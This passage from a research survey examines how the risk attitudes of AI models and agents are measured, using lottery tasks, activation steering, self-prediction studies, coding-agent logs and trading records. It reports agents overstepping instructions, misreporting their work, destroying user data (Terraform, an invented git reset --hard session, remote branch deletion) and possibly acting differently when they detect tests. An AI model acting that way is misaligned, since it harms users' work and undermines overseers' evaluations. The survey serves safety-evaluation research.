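
The results better fit the weaker hypothesis that newer models tend to apply one rule throughout, and that in a bare gamble this rule is usually expected value.

Ge and colleagues tested models in conditions a little closer to an agent's ordinary work. In half of their design, the model was given a list of 20 or 100 past payoffs instead of stated odds. The leading reasoning models changed their choices only moderately, but conversational models and most of the open reasoning models moved much further from expected value. Some of this change could be sensible. A loss with a 5% chance of occurring will be absent from a list of 20 payoffs about 36% of the time, so a model that ignores the loss may not have been shown it. An agent could miss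 a command's risk of failure in the same way if the command has succeeded all 20 times so far.

### Separating perceived danger from the decision

A model may run a dangerous command because it tolerates the risk or because it failed to detect it. Sun, Min and colleagues (2026) tried to distinguish these explanations in *Some Large Language Models Exhibit Consistent Risk Attitudes*. They gave six models and 100 people three simulated tasks: flying a drone through obstacles in unpredictable wind, deciding how urgently a patient needs care, and dividing money among investments. Each model and person rated the danger from 0 to 100, and the researchers sorted their decisions into five categories from most cautious to most aggressive.

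They then fitted a curve for each model in each task that gives the expected decision at every level of perceived danger. Their measure of risk attitude is the average height of the curve. Two models that both rate a patient's danger at 70 can therefore get different scores if one treats the case as more urgent.

Sun and colleagues report that the models ranked in the same order in all three tasks, with a coefficient of agreement of 1.00. They calculated this without Grok 4, which was the most aggressive of the six models in the drone task and the most cautious in the other two. With Grok 4 included, the reported ranks give a coefficient of about 0.62 and a p-value of about 0.10. The triage and investment rankings still agree perfectly, but each has a rank correlation of only 0.33 with the drone ranking.

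Grok 4's erratic decisions are some reason to treat it separately. In the triage task, it made its most common decision in only 66% of trials with similar danger ratings, whereas Claude Sonnet 4.5 did so in all of them. But the researchers kept Qwen3-Max in, even though it gave the least consistent danger ratings in the drone task. Also, excluding the one model that breaks a pattern always makes the pattern look stronger.

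The danger ratings are also an imperfect measure of belief. A cautious model might rate the same situation as more dangerous, and some of its caution would then be counted as belief. In the drone task, models gave the rating after the flight, so a collision could have raised it. The triage task penalised underestimating a patient's condition more than overestimating it, so a model that only maximised its score would also have leaned towards urgent care.

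In *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?*, Yamin, Tang and colleagues use probabilities instead of danger ratings. They ask a model how likely each possibility is and what it would choose, then infer the preferences that would best explain its choices. This separates belief from preference more clearly, provided the model acts on the probabilities it states.

Sun and colleagues' results offer modest evidence that a model's relative caution in one simulated task can carry over to another. They do not validate a lottery measure, because none of the tasks was a lottery.

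### Steering self-reports and choices separately

Kocielnik and colleagues used activation steering, which changes a language model's internal numbers as it runs. A model produces long lists of these numbers at each of its layers as it processes text. Researchers can compare the numbers under two contrasting conditions, such as descriptions of a thrill-seeker and of a cautious person, and take the difference as a direction. They can then add that direction to the model's numbers both while it fills in a questionnaire and while it plays a game. If the same disposition towards risk affects both tasks, the addition should change the model's behaviour in both.

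The researchers tested four open models of about 7 to 8 billion parameters. They measured behaviour with the Columbia Card Task and the balloon task, and collected self-reports with DOSPERT and a Big Five personality questionnaire. They counted an effect only if it was clearly larger than the effects of random directions.

Steering directions built from descriptions of risk-taking people or broad personality profiles changed models' self-reports in 31 of 40 combinations of method, model and questionnaire, but changed behaviour in none of the 40 combinations of method, model and task. Making the steering up to eight times stronger still did not change behaviour.

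Directions built from a model's own choices in a game moved behaviour in all 16 combinations but had only weak, inconsistent effects on self-reports. Only 7% of the behavioural effect carried over to the other game, so a direction that made a model turn over more cards barely affected how far it pumped the balloon.

Directions built from explicit instructions to take or avoid risk in a particular game changed both behaviour and self-reports, so they seemed to link the two. But the instructions contained phrases such as "as many cards as possible", and the researchers suspected that the directions might only encode a preference for large quantities. When they removed such surface cues, 32% of the effect on behaviour remained, compared with 74% for directions built from the model's own choices.

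The researchers could also combine two directions so that a model's self-report became more cautious while its play became riskier, or the reverse. These attempts succeeded 69% to 89% of the time, depending on the model. An auditor who relied on a questionnaire could therefore miss a change in behaviour, at least if someone had tampered with the model in this way.

This is strong evidence against relying on self-reports instead of observing these four models, but weaker evidence about deployed agents, which usually run on much larger models. The researchers also tested only single decisions, which they read from the probabilities the model assigned to each answer, and not long sequences of actions.

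*Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs* (Kocielnik, Han and colleagues, 2026), an earlier study by some of the same researchers, used prompts instead of steering. According to their later summary, it found that a model's stated intentions for a specific task agreed with its behaviour only within the same session, and only for behaviour under its deliberate control. Even that agreement may arise partly because the model acts in line with an answer it has just given.

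### How stable rankings fit with task-specific steering

Sun and colleagues' results suggest that models differ in a general way, while the steering results suggest that each game has its own controls. Both can be true because a ranking compares different models and steering changes a single one.

Suppose model A turns over 8 cards and pumps the balloon 20 times, while model B turns over 14 cards and pumps 40 times. B takes more risk in both games. Steering A with a direction derived from its own card choices might raise it to 12 cards but leave it at about 20 pumps. B would still take more risk in both games, even though steering changed A's behaviour almost only in the card game. Similarly, someone who takes a poker course may bet more aggressively without driving any faster, and may still be more careful than her brother at both.

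The ranking could come from differences in training that affect many tasks at once, while a direction extracted from one game captures only the model's habits in that game. The ranking may also have little to do with risk. For instance, a model that tends to pick the middle option might keep the same rank in several tasks for that reason alone.

If models' rankings are stable, a company that deploys agents may learn something by comparing two models on a simulated task before it chooses one. But if it trains or steers a model to be cautious in that task, it should not expect the model to become more cautious elsewhere. A developer that trained its model to score well on a lottery measure could also make the measure useless for comparing that model with others.

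### Predicting behaviour from what models say

Instead of using a lottery, a company could ask a model what it would do. *Strangers to Themselves* (Blandfort and Pawar, 2026) tested this approach on nine behavioural evaluations with twelve model entries, three of which repeated other entries with reasoning switched on. The evaluations covered topics such as reward hacking, lying under pressure and breaking rules as an agent. In each one, the researchers measured how often the model showed a given behaviour under different conditions and compared these rates with various predictions.

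| Source of the prediction | Average correlation with measured behaviour |
|---|---|
| The model's answer about itself, from a description of the situation | 0.04 |
| The model's answer about itself, after seeing the exact test items | 0.24 |
| The model's answer about capable AI agents in general, after seeing the items | 0.28 |
| Other models' answers about themselves, after seeing the items | 0.35 |
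| Other models' measured behaviour | 0.53 |

Asking models about themselves rather than about AI agents in general did not improve their predictions of their own behaviour. Their answers also fitted other models' behaviour almost as well as their own. Blandfort and Pawar conclude that a model's account of itself is mostly a general theory of how AI assistants behave. On the six evaluations in which a high rate was harmful, models working from a description also judged themselves more favourably, predicting rates 15 percentage points lower for themselves than for agents in general.

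Other models' behaviour can be a poor guide to the target model's. On one of the two evaluations of whether agents follow policies, the correlation between them was −0.09, and no method did better than 0.24. Both policy evaluations were among those on which the models differed most, so information about a particular model would have been most useful there.

As well as asking the target model questions, the researchers observed its behaviour in new scenarios that a model had generated to resemble each evaluation. The average correlation between behaviour in the scenarios and in the evaluations was only 0.14, although it reached 0.56 for an evaluation of harmful conduct by agents. This is discouraging for using toy tasks to predict an agent's behaviour at work, because toy tasks usually resemble that work less closely than the scenarios resembled the evaluations.

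These correlations show whether a method predicts the situations in which a given model will misbehave more often. A lottery measure gives each model one score, which would normally be used to rank models by risk. That ranking could still be accurate even if models have little insight into their own conduct.

Research on preferences other than risk attitude has produced similar results. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026) fitted preference rankings to seven models' choices between pairs of outcomes. The rankings predicted further choices of the same kind with an average accuracy of 94.4%, but the preferences did not work as incentives in the behavioural experiments. *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026) used preferences estimated from models' answers to predict the final round of several games, when the models had no later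 moves to plan for. The predictions were most consistently wrong about the model's own monetary payoff, which most lottery measures use.

In *When Do LLM Preferences Predict Downstream Behavior?*, Slama, Souly and colleagues (2026) tested whether models act on their preferences about various entities without being told to. Blandfort and Pawar list this among the studies where stated preferences predict behaviour in particular settings, while Mikaelson and colleagues cite it as evidence that stated preferences do not correlate strongly with what agents do. These descriptions are compatible if preferences affect only some kinds of behaviour.

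How well a model's ranking of values matches its choices can depend on which answers it is allowed to give. *Mind the Gap* (Mahajan, Kendiukhov and colleagues, 2026) compared how 24 models ranked 16 values, such as privacy and truthfulness, with the ranking implied by their choices in 3,000 dilemmas. When models had to pick one of two values, the rank correlation for Llama 3.1 405B was about 0.2. It rose to about 0.7 when the model could also answer that the values were equal or that it depended, because this removed weak preferences from the ranking. But when models could give such answers in the dilemmas as well, the correlation fell to near zero or below for many of them, because they abstained so often that few choices remained to compare.

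Mahajan and colleagues studied values, not risk, but lottery measures also restrict the possible answers. On the token ladder, a model can choose only the gamble or the sure amount. An agent at work can usually do something else, such as make a backup, ask the user or stop. Two models with the same certainty equivalent may differ greatly in how often they ask the user, and the ladder cannot record this difference.

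### When a model recognises a test

Models may also behave differently because they recognise that they are being tested, which researchers call evaluation awareness. A model might notice an artificial company name, an implausibly convenient temptation or a task described in its training data. The token ladder's prompt explicitly describes the task as a choice game. Holt and Laury's price list and the balloon task appear in many papers, so a model could also repeat material about them from its training data. Ge and colleagues changed the classic gambles slightly to make this less likely.

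A model that recognises a test may behave more carefully if it has learned that evaluators reward caution, or take risks it would otherwise avoid if it concludes that nothing real is at stake. If every model shifted by the same amount, their ranking would not change, but some models may recognise tests more often than others or react to them more strongly.

Suppose model A deletes files without a backup in 10% of cases when it believes the work is real, but in only 2% when it thinks it is in a test. Model B does so in 6% of cases regardless. If A recognises three-quarters of the tests, its measured rate will be

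0.75 × 2% + 0.25 × 10% = 4%.

A will look safer than B in the tests but be more dangerous in deployment. More tests of the same kind would not correct this ranking and would make it look more certain.

Needham and colleagues (2025) found that models often detect when they are being evaluated, and Mikaelson and colleagues cite this as a reason to distrust answers about hypothetical situations. Blandfort and Pawar say that their controls could not detect evaluation awareness. Some of the leading models in their study hardly ever misbehaved in the agentic evaluations, which could mean either that they are well behaved or that they detected the test.

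Deployment logs are less affected by this problem because the work is real, but an agent can still mistake a real task for a test. If it believes the files are fake, it may take less care and do real damage.

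## Shell commands in the logs of coding agents

Coding agents do much of their work in the shell, where a single command can permanently destroy files, so their logs are a natural place to look for risky conduct with real consequences. However, nobody collected the existing logs for this purpose, and none includes a count of risky acts by model to compare with lottery scores. A researcher would have to produce that count, and its value would depend heavily on which logs they used.

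### The available logs

The largest public collection is AgentLogs, with 28.5 million tool calls, while *SWE-chat* has about 2 million. *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) covers 20,574 sessions, combining an earlier version of SWE-chat with 14,789 chat histories that developers had exported with the tool SpecStory. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) uses private data on 998,481 tool calls made through the company's API, which lets customers' software use its Claude models.

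| Collection | Size | How the data got in | What outsiders can read | Model labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AgentLogs | 635,886 sessions, 40,565 repositories | Every available session on GitHub's cloud platform, for public repositories with at least 10 stars | Prompts, reasoning, commands, results | Missing for 25.3% |
| *SWE-chat* | Almost 18,000 sessions, 707 repositories | Developers installed a logging tool and published the records | Prompts, commands, results, some reasoning | Present, mostly Claude |
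| SpecStory exports | 14,789 sessions, 1,441 repositories | Developers exported their chats to public repositories | Chats, with some tool calls missing | None |
| Anthropic's API sample | 998,481 tool calls | Random sample of customers' calls | Published totals only | Claude only |

Richards and colleagues mention a Microsoft study of 13.5 million conversations with coding agents, far more than any public collection holds, but Microsoft published only aggregate figures. Another dataset, TraceLab, is public but leaves out the prompts, the tool inputs and the agents' output, so a researcher could not tell from it whether a shell call listed a folder or deleted it.

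The range of models recorded in AgentLogs limits this test more than the number of sessions does. Claude models ran 56.4% of the sessions and GPT models ran 17.5%, while every other recorded family ran 0.1% or less. The three most common versions (Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.3-Codex) ran 52.8% of all sessions. With only three models, a correlation between lottery scores and conduct would have to exceed 0.99 to be significant at the 5% level. Including rarer versions would add some data points, but nearly all would come from the same two companies.

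The mix of coding agents in SWE-chat has become more varied, as Anthropic's Claude Code fell from 85% of sessions in April 2026 to 69% in September. About 16% of sessions still come from one repository, which belongs to the company that makes the logging tool, so that team's habits and rules strongly affect the totals.

Developers also choose which model gets which job. The research organisation Transluce judged 8,600 real sessions, from SWE-chat and its own traffic, for *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* (2026). Transluce warns that its comparisons between models are unreliable because each model ran on a different, non-random subset. If a developer uses an expensive model for database migrations and a cheap one to fix spelling mistakes, the expensive model will face more dangerous decisions and may do more damage even if it is more careful.

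### Sandboxes and local machines

A larger difficulty is that the most complete logs come from environments where mistakes do little harm. If an agent deletes the whole project folder in an AgentLogs sandbox, the repository on GitHub remains intact and the developer can start another session, losing a few minutes of computing. An agent that deletes files freely in these conditions may be acting sensibly, so its behaviour there is weak evidence of what it would do on a developer's laptop.

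Some actions in AgentLogs have effects that outlast the sandbox, such as posting a comment, opening a pull request or pushing changes to a shared branch. GitHub operations make up 3.8% of the tool calls, or about 1.1 million, though many only read issues. Another 10.7 million calls use the shell, and some of these also push changes. A researcher looking for real stakes in this collection should start with actions that affect things outside the sandbox and mostly ignore file deletions.

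SWE-chat and the SpecStory exports include local sessions on developers' own machines, where a deletion can destroy something that exists nowhere else. But the developers are volunteers, and if a SWE-chat user abandons the agent's output entirely, the log never reaches the dataset.

If developers withhold damaging sessions more often than others, public logs understate how often agents destroy work. Suppose an agent destroys work in 100 of 10,000 sessions, and developers publish half of those sessions but 90% of the others. The public collection would contain 50 destructive sessions out of 8,960, a rate of 0.56% instead of 1%. If a second agent destroyed work in 200 of 10,000 sessions, its published rate would be 1.12% instead of 2%, so it would still look twice as risky as the first. The comparison holds because developers withheld destructive sessions at the same rate for both agents. It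 would fail if, say, one agent's users were professionals who hid embarrassing failures and the other's were hobbyists who published them.

The two kinds of log are therefore most useful together. AgentLogs can give more trustworthy rates because it covers a large and fairly complete set of sessions, but the stakes in those sessions are low compared with SWE-chat's. If several model versions ranked in the same order in both, that would be better evidence of a stable difference between them than either result alone. A disagreement would be hard to interpret because the software around the models also differs. Nearly all of AgentLogs comes from GitHub's Copilot agent, and most of SWE-chat comes from Claude Code.

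### Acts that developers objected to

Tang and colleagues come closest to surveying what goes wrong in real sessions. They used GPT-5.4 to read each session and extract episodes in which a developer corrected the agent or complained. A second pass removed episodes that the quoted evidence did not support, leaving 16,118 of 29,896. Two experts checked 200 of those and judged 93% genuine.

The episodes fall into seven overlapping main categories. In the largest, the agent violated an explicit instruction (38.33% of episodes). In another, which Tang and colleagues call self-initiated overreach, it went beyond the request on its own initiative (10.20%). In the rest, it misread what the developer wanted (26.95%), misreported its own work (22.58%), wrote faulty code (17.82%), misdiagnosed the project (11.56%) or ran malformed commands (2.87%).

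None of these categories measures risk-taking. The largest, violated instructions, includes ignored requests to stop asking for confirmation, so an agent can fall into it by being too cautious. Overreach is often harmless. In one episode, a developer asked why a slide was in landscape format, and the agent assumed this was a mistake and changed the document's proportions. The developer had wanted landscape and had not asked for a change, but the change was easy to undo.

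The researchers' separate damage scale is more relevant. In 90.50% of episodes, the only harm the agent did was to waste the developer's effort or reduce their trust. Another 8.44% involved damage that was easy to reverse, and just 11 episodes, or 0.07%, involved damage that was hard to reverse. In most of those 11, the agent crossed an explicit limit on what it was allowed to do. One agent rewrote a project's Git history and deleted uncommitted work, and another finalised a release without confirmation. Five of the 11 episodes caused damage outside the project, and four caused damage in the wider project.

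In one case the researchers describe, a developer wanted to let users log in without a password. The agent used Terraform, a program that builds and alters cloud systems from configuration files, to change the settings for the online service that stored the user accounts. According to the developer, the change replaced the account database and destroyed existing user data. Git could restore the configuration file but not the accounts. The agent then proposed further changes that would have deleted the database again.

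The count of 11 hard-to-reverse cases is uncertain. When two researchers labelled 100 random episodes, they agreed on the severity of the damage in 71%, and GPT-5.4 matched their final answer in 64%. At a rate of 0.07%, a sample of that size has about a 7% chance of including any hard-to-reverse cases, so the check is almost no evidence of how well the model recognises them. Tang and colleagues also ran their procedure on 500 sessions with Claude Opus 4.8 and report that such cases stayed below 2%. A rate just under 2% would mean about 320 cases in the full set. It is safe to conclude that developers seldom complain of permanent damage.

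Developers can complain only about damage they notice, and the study excludes any agent action that drew no visible objection. Its second pass discarded roughly 2,060 candidate episodes because the agent had done something unrequested but the developer had not protested. Some of those actions may have been risky and turned out well. A test of risk attitude needs to include them, because an agent that deletes a folder without checking it takes the same risk whether or not the folder contained anything valuable.

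Agents on the command line violated explicit instructions in 49.49% of episodes, compared with 32.26% for agents inside a code editor. In episodes with damage to code, files or systems, the damage reached something outside the project in 7.82% of command-line cases and 1.60% of editor cases. Command-line agents more often deploy software and call outside services, so a study of irreversible actions would find more of them in command-line logs. Tang and colleagues did not compare models. The SpecStory exports do not record which model was used, and Claude models wrote 94.9% of the labelled responses in the version of SWE-chat they used.

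### Anthropic's estimate of irreversible actions

Anthropic's study started from actions rather than complaints. Claude classified each of the 998,481 tool calls by risk, autonomy, human involvement and whether its effect could be undone. It classified 0.8% of them, about 8,000 calls, as apparently irreversible. Anthropic gives the example of sending an email to a customer.

This is the best available indication of how common such actions are across many kinds of agent, but it has serious weaknesses. The researchers could not read the underlying data because of privacy restrictions, though they checked the classifications against internal data where they could. Some of the actions may have been simulated. Anthropic could not tell whether a financial trade that Claude ordered took place, and it believes that many of the apparent data thefts were security evaluations.

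Small classification errors matter when an event is this rare. Suppose only 0.3% of the calls were irreversible, and Claude recognised all of them but also mislabelled one in 200 of the others. It would then report 0.8%, and most of the 8,000 calls it flagged would be false alarms. Claude could also miss irreversible calls, because a call that looks harmless in isolation may overwrite the only copy of a file.

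An irreversible action is not necessarily risky. If an agent sends the right invoice at a user's request, nobody can unsend it, but the agent has taken no unusual chance. Anthropic had no reliable way to link separate API calls into sessions, so the sample cannot be used to measure how often an agent faced a choice between an irreversible action and a safer one. The sample also overrepresents long jobs, because an agent that edits files 200 times is 200 times as likely to appear in it as one that makes a single call.

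The study's figures on human approval come from a different sample, of Claude Code sessions. By default, users must approve each action, but they can switch to automatic approval. Users with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent run fully automatically in about 20% of sessions, and this share was above 40% by 750 sessions. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in around 9% of turns compared with 5% for users with about ten sessions. With experience, users seem to move from checking each step in advance to watching the agent and stepping in.

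How commands are approved affects any comparison of models by the damage they do. Manual approval lets a user refuse a dangerous command that would run under automatic approval. If experienced users, who more often use automatic approval, prefer a certain model, more of its bad proposals will run, and it will look riskier than a model that makes the same proposals to beginners. A study should therefore record the commands an agent proposed as well as those it carried out.

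### Coding a hard reset

A criterion for risk-taking has to be built from individual decisions. The Git command `git reset --hard` makes a good example because it is common, short and sometimes destructive. It returns the tracked files in a project to their last committed state, and any changes that the developer has not committed disappear. Here is an invented session on a developer's laptop:

```
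task      Get the login fix from main and run the tests
step 8    shell      git status --short
          result      M src/auth.py
                      M src/session.py
step 9    shell      git pull
          result     error: Your local changes to the following files
                     would be overwritten by merge: src/auth.py
step 10   reasoning  The local edits are blocking the pull. A hard reset
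                     will clear them.
step 11   shell      git reset --hard
          result     HEAD is now at 4f2c91a Add session timeout
step 12   shell      git pull
          result     Fast-forward
```

The agent had not touched either file before step 8, so the edits were the developer's.

The coder first extracts the command at step 11, along with its arguments, the folder it ran in and the steps leading up to it. Searching only for the exact words `git reset --hard` can miss other ways of discarding the same edits. An agent can use `git restore .` or `git checkout -f`, or put the reset in a script and run it. If one model usually uses `restore` and another usually uses `reset`, a narrow search will make the first look safer.

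The coder then judges whether anyone could have undone the command, given the state of the project just before it ran. The same command can fall anywhere between harmless and disastrous:

| Situation | What the reset removes | Can someone recover it? |
|---|---|---|
| No uncommitted changes | Nothing | Nothing to recover |
| Cloud sandbox, with edits the agent made in this session | The agent's own recent work | Usually, because the log contains the edits |
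| Laptop, reset to an older commit | Recent commits on the branch | Yes, because Git keeps them for weeks by default |
| Laptop, with the developer's uncommitted edits | Work that Git may never have stored | Only from a backup or the editor's own history |

The invented session belongs in the last row. At step 8, Git listed two modified files whose changes the developer had neither committed nor staged, so Git had no copy of them. No backup appears in the log. The coder should mark the reset as irreversible on the available evidence, and should not change the mark if the developer later finds a copy in the editor's history, because the agent didn't know about that copy when it acted.

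The next step is to look for a safer action that would also have completed the task. The agent could have run `git stash`, which saves the uncommitted edits and clears them from the working files, then pulled the login fix and restored the edits with `git stash pop`. If the developer and the fix had changed the same lines, Git would have reported a conflict and kept the saved copy. Stashing takes one more command and possibly some work to resolve the conflict. The agent could also have asked the developer. If the developer's edits had been broken and the task had been to remove them, stashing would have been pointless, and there would be no decision point to code.

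After that, the coder checks whether the user requested or approved the action. "Discard my changes and update" implies permission to throw away unfinished work, but "get the login fix" does not. Qu (2026), in *Overeager Coding Agents*, gave agents harmless tasks with and without a statement of what they were authorised to do. Claude Code exceeded its authority in 17.1% of the paired scenarios without the statement and in none with it. The reported significance level is consistent with 13 cases in 76 pairs, so the exact percentage is uncertain, but removing the statement also raised the rate by 12 to 17 percentage points on every base model that the compared agents shared. A coder who ignores the user's instructions could therefore mistake a difference in how users write prompts for a difference between models.

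Annotators should record separately whether the user asked for the command, approved it when prompted, turned on automatic approval or did none of these. Clicking "approve" is weak evidence that the user understood the danger, since Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that users accept 93% of permission prompts. An approved reset still belongs in the record of the agent's choices because the agent proposed it. Recording approval is harder with AgentLogs because its session records often lack the project's instruction file or the comment thread that prompted the work. If these don't appear elsewhere in the log, an annotator could mark an authorised reset as unauthorised.

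To turn such cases into a rate, the coder must also count the opportunities, including those where the agent did the safe thing. As a rough starting point, SWE-chat's breakdown of tool calls lists 208,746 Git and GitHub commands and 245,291 basic file commands. But the second group includes both `rm`, which deletes files, and `ls`, which lists them, and most Git commands only inspect or save work. The coder can search these commands for decision points, but can't use the totals as counts of them.

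Git's error message at step 9 is a better marker because it appears when local changes block a pull, whatever the agent does next. A researcher can search command output for this message and then record whether the agent stashed, committed, reset or asked, which avoids selecting only cases where the agent did damage. However, a careful agent may stash the edits before it pulls and never see the message. Suppose an agent meets the error 40 times and resets in 4 of those cases, but stashes in advance on 60 other occasions. Its reset rate is 10% if the study counts only the errors and 4% if it counts all 100 occasions. The search should therefore also cover cases where `git status` listed changed files shortly before a pull or a change of branch.

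Measuring how often an agent takes a rare action requires many decision points. To distinguish an agent that destroys work at 2% of decision points from one that does so at 4%, with the usual 80% power, a study needs about 1,140 independent decision points per agent. Several resets in one session are not independent, because an agent that faces no consequences for the first is likely to repeat it.

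Finally, two people should code the same cases separately, without knowing which model was involved or what happened afterwards. They should not rely on the percentage of cases on which they agree. Suppose each of them marks 20 of 1,000 commands as needlessly destructive, but only 10 are the same commands. They agree on 98% of the cases, almost entirely because most commands are obviously harmless. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for the agreement expected by chance, is

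(0.980 − 0.961) / (1 − 0.961) ≈ 0.49,

and each coder confirms only half of the other's positive cases. Tang and colleagues chose percentage agreement because kappa can be low when one category dominates, even if coders mostly agree. That is a fair objection to using kappa alone, but agreement on the positive cases is what matters here, so a study should report it separately. Qu obtained a kappa of 0.73 when re-annotating 50 samples, which suggests that people can code unauthorised actions fairly consistently.

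A language model could do most of the labeling once people had validated it on enough destructive cases. Transluce's procedure includes a useful safeguard, in which a second model argues against each severe verdict before deciding whether to keep it. Even perfect labels would show only that the agent chose a needlessly dangerous command, not whether it accepted the danger or overlooked it.

### Giving several models the same session

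Developers choose which models they use, but researchers can avoid this problem by continuing the same real session with several models. Lim and Neo (2026), in *Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits*, cut 100 SWE-chat sessions partway through. From there, an "auditor" model wrote the user's messages and the command results, while the model under test played the agent. They ran three models through three scenarios, for a total of 900 audits. A judge model then gave separate scores for how far the agent went beyond its instructions and how serious the consequences were. It also marked close calls, a practice that human coders could adopt.

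In one scenario, the user only asked questions, such as why some code was slow, and the researchers recorded whether the model changed anything. Kimi K3 made changes about twice as often as the next model. A different model had the highest rate in each of the other two scenarios. Average scores on a general 1-to-10 scale of overeagerness ranged only from 1.38 for GPT-5.6 Terra to 1.53 for Kimi K3. Each model's score differed by 0.47 to 0.67 points between its best and worst scenarios, while the gap between models within a scenario never exceeded 0.43.

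Lottery measures give each model a single place in a ranking, but the order of these models changed from scenario to scenario. A lottery score could at best predict their average behavior, which hardly differed between models. However, the scenarios tested whether models followed the user's instructions more than whether they were willing to gamble, so a set of decisions like the hard reset might produce a more stable ranking.

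The sessions seemed realistic to a judge model, which picked the continued sessions as the more realistic of a pair about as often as the original ones (42% and 43%). None of the 900 audits contained an outright statement by a model that it was being tested, and only five contained a suspicion that it might be. Because the auditor invented the files and error messages, Lim and Neo could compare models fairly, but the models' actions had no real consequences.

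### Incident reports

Companies and news outlets have reported cases in which agents destroyed real data. Anthropic's engineers keep an internal log of such incidents. In their article on auto mode, they report that an agent misinterpreted an instruction and deleted branches from a remote Git repository. In the version they describe, a user asked the agent to "clean up old branches". The agent listed the remote branches, selected some by a pattern in their names and issued a command to delete them, although the user may have meant only the local copies.

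The case shows that a vague request can lead a real agent to a destructive command when it could have listed the branches and asked. It does not show how often this happens, because Anthropic does not report how many branch-cleanup requests its agents handled. The same article mentions 52 dangerous actions that the company collected from real sessions as examples for testing a safety system, but it does not report how many sessions gave agents the chance to do something similar.

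Adding more incidents would not fix this. A popular agent will appear in more reports than an obscure one because more people use it. People also report damage much more readily than near misses, so an agent that deletes a database may never make the news if there was a good backup.

Experiments can supply the missing denominator, but it is a number of test tasks, not ordinary jobs. *SNARE* (2026) cites reports of agents deleting records and wiping databases, then tests coding agents on harmless tasks that could lead them to exceed their instructions. The agents took an unauthorised action in 19.51% of the tasks. Because the researchers designed the tasks to provoke such actions and adapted them as they went, this figure does not show how often agents overstep in ordinary jobs. It also does not conflict with Anthropic's 0.8%, which is a share of all tool calls, or with Tang and colleagues'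 0.07%, which is a share of complaints.

Incident reports are still useful for deciding what to look for in the logs. A researcher who searched only for deleted files would miss `git push --delete`, which removes a branch from a shared server without deleting any files on the agent's machine. In AgentLogs, that command is one of the few kinds of deletion whose effects would outlast the sandbox.

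## Trades and purchases made by agents

Trades and purchases are easier to assess than shell commands because the log shows how much money was at stake, while a researcher has to judge how much harm a shell command could have done. But an agent may bet heavily because it tolerates risk or because it thinks the bet is very good, and logs rarely record what the agent expected.

### Inferring risk aversion from an investment

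Economists have a standard rule for dividing money between a risky asset and a safe one:

share in the risky asset = expected excess return / (risk aversion × variance)

The excess return is what the risky asset earns beyond the safe one, and the variance is the square of the risky asset's volatility. Risk aversion in this rule is the r in Holt and Laury's utility function, so zero means risk neutrality and higher values mean more caution.

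Suppose an agent keeps half of its money in a share fund and half in cash. The fund's volatility is 20% a year, and the agent expects it to earn 5% more than cash. The agent's risk aversion is then

0.05 / (0.5 × 0.2²) = 2.5.

If the agent expected the fund to earn 10% more than cash, the same position would imply a risk aversion of 5. If it expected 5% more but thought the volatility was 30%, the implied risk aversion would be about 1.1. The log shows the same half-and-half split in all three cases, so a researcher can't infer the agent's risk attitude from it unless it also contains the agent's forecasts.

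A researcher could reasonably assume that the agent expects the historical average return from a fund that someone holds for decades. The same assumption makes little sense for a bet on tomorrow's bitcoin price, because traders usually make such bets because they expect something other than the average.

The rule also gives a reason to doubt that lottery scores carry over to investments. The agent in the first section that valued the token gamble at 8 had r = 0.24. An agent with that level of risk aversion who followed the rule would put 5.2 times its wealth into the fund, mostly with borrowed money. An agent that treats a token game as separate from its wealth could easily score 0.24 on the ladder and still invest cautiously.

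### Public records of trading

Public records of agents trading real money go back to late 2025. Nof1's *Exploring the Limits of Large Language Models as Quant Traders* describes the first season of Alpha Arena, in which six models traded cryptocurrency derivatives. *Prediction Arena* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes models betting on real events. *Operating-Layer Controls for Onchain Language-Model Agents Under Real Capital* (Barton, Constantakis and colleagues, 2026) reports on DX Terminal Pro, where members of the public funded their own agents. The same group's later paper, *What LLM Trading Agents Actually Do in Production* (2026), adds a successor system, DXAP.

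| Record | Models | Money | Period | What limited or set the risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alpha Arena, season 1 | Six | $10,000 each | 18 October to 3 November 2025 | Models chose their own leverage and were told to maximise profit |
| Alpha Arena, season 1.5 | Eight | $10,000 each | About two weeks, to early December 2025 | Four competitions with different instructions |
| Prediction Arena | Six | $10,000 each | 57 days, January to March 2026 | No borrowing, and at most 15% of the account in one market |
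| DX Terminal Pro | One, in 3,505 accounts | About 5,000 ETH from users | 21 days, February to March 2026 | Users' settings |
| DXAP | Mostly one, in 500 to 599 accounts | Mostly simulated accounts of $10,000, a few real | 69 days, June to August 2026 | Users' settings |

Anthropic's sample of API calls also includes trades, but the company could not confirm that they took place.

### A bitcoin trade in Alpha Arena

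The models in Alpha Arena traded perpetual futures, contracts that let a trader bet on a coin's price rising or falling without owning the coin. The trader puts down a deposit and takes a position several times larger, and the ratio of the position to the deposit is the leverage. If the price moves far enough against the trader, the exchange liquidates (closes) the position and the trader loses most or all of the deposit.

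Every two or three minutes, each model received the latest prices and the state of its account. To trade, it had to give a target price for exiting at a profit, a stop-loss price for exiting at a loss, and a confidence score from 0 to 1. The log therefore contains some information about the model's expectations for each trade.

Nof1 published one trade in full. On 19 October 2025, Claude Sonnet 4.5 had an account worth $10,259 and bought 0.62 bitcoin at about $107,983, at 20x leverage. The position was worth about $66,900, or 6.5 times the account. The plan was to sell at $111,000, for a gain of about $1,871, or at $106,361, for a loss of about $1,005. The model's output included a confidence of 0.72.

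Suppose this score is the probability p that the price reaches the target before the stop. With an account A, a gain G and a loss L, the risk aversion that would make this the ideal size for the bet is

ln[pG / ((1 − p)L)] / ln[(A + G) / (A − L)].

When p is 0.72, the result is about 5.8, which indicates quite a cautious trader. If the model's actual estimate were 0.40, the result would be 0.8, and at 0.35 it would be roughly zero. This order could therefore have come from a cautious trader with high confidence or a nearly risk-neutral trader with lower confidence. The calculation also ignores fees and the model's existing bet on another coin.

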